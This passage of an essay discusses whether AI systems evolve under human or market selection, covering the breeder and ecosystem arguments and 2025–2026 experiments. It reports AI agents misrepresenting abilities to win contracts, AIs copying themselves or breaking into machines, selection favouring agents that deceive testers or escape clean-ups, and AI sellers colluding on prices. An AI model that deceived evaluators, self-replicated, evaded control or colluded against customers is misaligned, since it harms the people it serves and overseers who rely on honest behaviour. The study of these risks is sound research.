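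Boudry and Friederich think AI development is closer to breeding than to natural selection. People decided what to build, copy and withdraw, so GPT-5 did not come from GPT-4 competing and reproducing in the wild. Developers also borrow ideas from one another and redesign whole systems at once, so AI has no separate lines of descent that change in small steps. Boudry and Friederich accept that breeders can want bad things. Some people breed fighting dogs, and an army could breed a very lethal AI.

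Competition between breeders need not make their products dangerous either. Airlines compete hard, but flying has become much safer because passengers, regulators and courts punish airlines for crashes. Pan Am paid heavily for the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, and this contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer.

Aviation is a favourable example, though, because passengers want safe planes for their own sake and crashes are obvious. A company that buys a ruthless trading AI may profit while strangers bear the losses, and any dishonesty by the AI may go unnoticed.

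Boudry and Friederich consider whether an AI might hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. They answer that such deception presupposes selfishness, so it can't explain how selfishness evolved. But the first deceptive AI could arise by accident. Testers who can see only how an AI behaves may keep the deceptive one because it seems honest, and discard another that honestly reports its failures. Over many versions, this would favour AIs that are good at passing tests.

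The evolutionary and AI researchers Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue similarly in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that as AIs become more complex, people can judge them only by their behaviour, and that no set of tests will reliably reveal a rare but catastrophic failure. Earlier that year, they distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people control which AIs reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry likens the first to domestication and the second to domestic animals going feral.

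Both sides agree that AIs would be very dangerous if they copied themselves freely and competed for computers and money, but they disagree about how close this is. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, Müller and his co-authors warned that any imperfect attempt to control AI reproduction would select for the ability to escape, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. If a clean-up deleted 999 of every 1,000 unauthorised copies, the survivors would mostly be the hardest to find.

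Boudry answers that computer viruses have spread since the 1980s without taking over the internet. But his paper with Friederich lists most computer viruses as an example of copying without variation, which makes them a poor guide to AIs that can rewrite their own code. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other machines to do so, though they accept that this is not yet evolution. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to agree on measurable signs that a system has become able to evolve, because the difference between a breeder and an ecosystem is otherwise hard to enforce.

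### When sharing pays

In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, Vallstrom (2024) argues more hopefully that AIs will evolve but that this will not make them selfish. Vallstrom imagines foragers whose luck varies from day to day. A forager who shares when she is lucky keeps an unlucky neighbour alive, and the neighbour later does the same for her. If she kept everything, she would die the first time she found nothing.

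Sharing food works because the first meal is worth more than the tenth. Suppose the benefit of *x* units of food is log₂(1 + *x*), and on each trip one of two foragers finds 14 units and the other finds none. If they don't share, the lucky one gets a benefit of 3.9 and the other gets nothing. If they split the food equally, each gets 3. After two trips, with each forager lucky once, each has a total benefit of 6 if they share and 3.9 if they don't.

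Vallstrom expects cooperation to increase as societies grow richer, because giving things away is less of a sacrifice for them. He thinks very advanced AIs would be under similar pressure, and that this might explain why we see no sign of aliens colonising whole galaxies. The evidence is mixed. In experiments where one person proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, people reject unfair offers less often when more money is at stake, which Vallstrom counts as cooperation. But the proposers also offer a smaller share. And the lack of visible colonisation is evidence of cooperative aliens only if advanced aliens exist.

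A bigger problem is that AIs may not have diminishing returns. A forager can eat only so much, but an AI that copies itself onto every computer it gets may gain as much from the hundredth as from the first. If the benefit of 14 computers is 14, splitting them equally between two AIs gives each 7, so sharing no longer increases the total. Vallstrom replies that evolution does not always favour the fastest reproduction, and that no population can grow exponentially for ever, because each member takes up space. That is true, but AIs could still compete for the space that remains.

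His own computer model shows another limit. Individuals in it share generously because generosity gets them better partners, and they offer more than half when a good partner directly adds to what they earn. People would benefit from such generosity among AI systems only if they were useful partners.

### What recent experiments selected for

Boudry and Friederich are more likely to be right where people control which AIs get copied and can check the traits they care about. Hendrycks is more likely to be right where AIs control their own copying, or where buyers reward results without seeing how the AI got them. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have begun to test parts of this.

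In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up markets of 20 AI agents that answered arithmetic problems. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their written instructions. Each began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one that had a rewritten version of a profitable agent's instructions. They didn't tell the agents about the payments or how well they were doing.

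One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, so three mistakes in a row would bankrupt a new agent. The other charged one unit for every token, or piece of a word, an agent wrote, and did not check answers. The average agent started out using 309 tokens a round, which would bankrupt it in the fifth round. A third group had no payments, and the researchers replaced two agents at random each round.

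| | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 383 |

The rise under random replacement was not statistically significant, but rewriting the instructions may have improved accuracy somewhat even without selection. Rewriting can't explain why accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens. That market didn't reward wrong answers, but agents that wrote out their working got more answers right and went bankrupt sooner, so answers became both shorter and less accurate. By the end, one agent's instructions described it as "a silent calculator". In the terms of the Price equation, accuracy had a negative covariance with success.

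This was a breeder scenario, because people controlled all the copying. They still bred nearly useless agents, which supports the warning about judging AIs by a few visible traits. It is weaker evidence about real markets, since customers would soon abandon a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten. The danger is greater where customers can't recognize errors, as with wrong medical or legal advice that sounds right.

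Competition can also favour lying. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying and colleagues (2026) had agents compete for contracts and revise their own strategies. Across 50 scenarios and six models, the agents drifted towards deception, even where they could have done well honestly. They won bids by misrepresenting their abilities, which had not changed, and increasingly justified doing so. The deception therefore arose from learning under competition rather than selection between agents.

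The evidence on cooperation varies by model. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents could give money to one another and the more successful half of each generation advised the next. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5, and decreased with GPT-4o. In a 2026 study by Tian, AI sellers learned to cooperate by keeping prices high, which benefited them at their customers' expense.

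Hanson's proposal also needs variety, which selection can use up. In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder. The market with fines kept about five of its 20 founding lines. *The sterile society*, an August 2026 paper, describes a similar loss of variety among people, as recommendation systems and chatbots keep repeating what is already popular. Markets for AI might therefore produce another monoculture like the one Hanson wants to escape, unless someone kept groups of AIs apart, as Wade did with his beetles.
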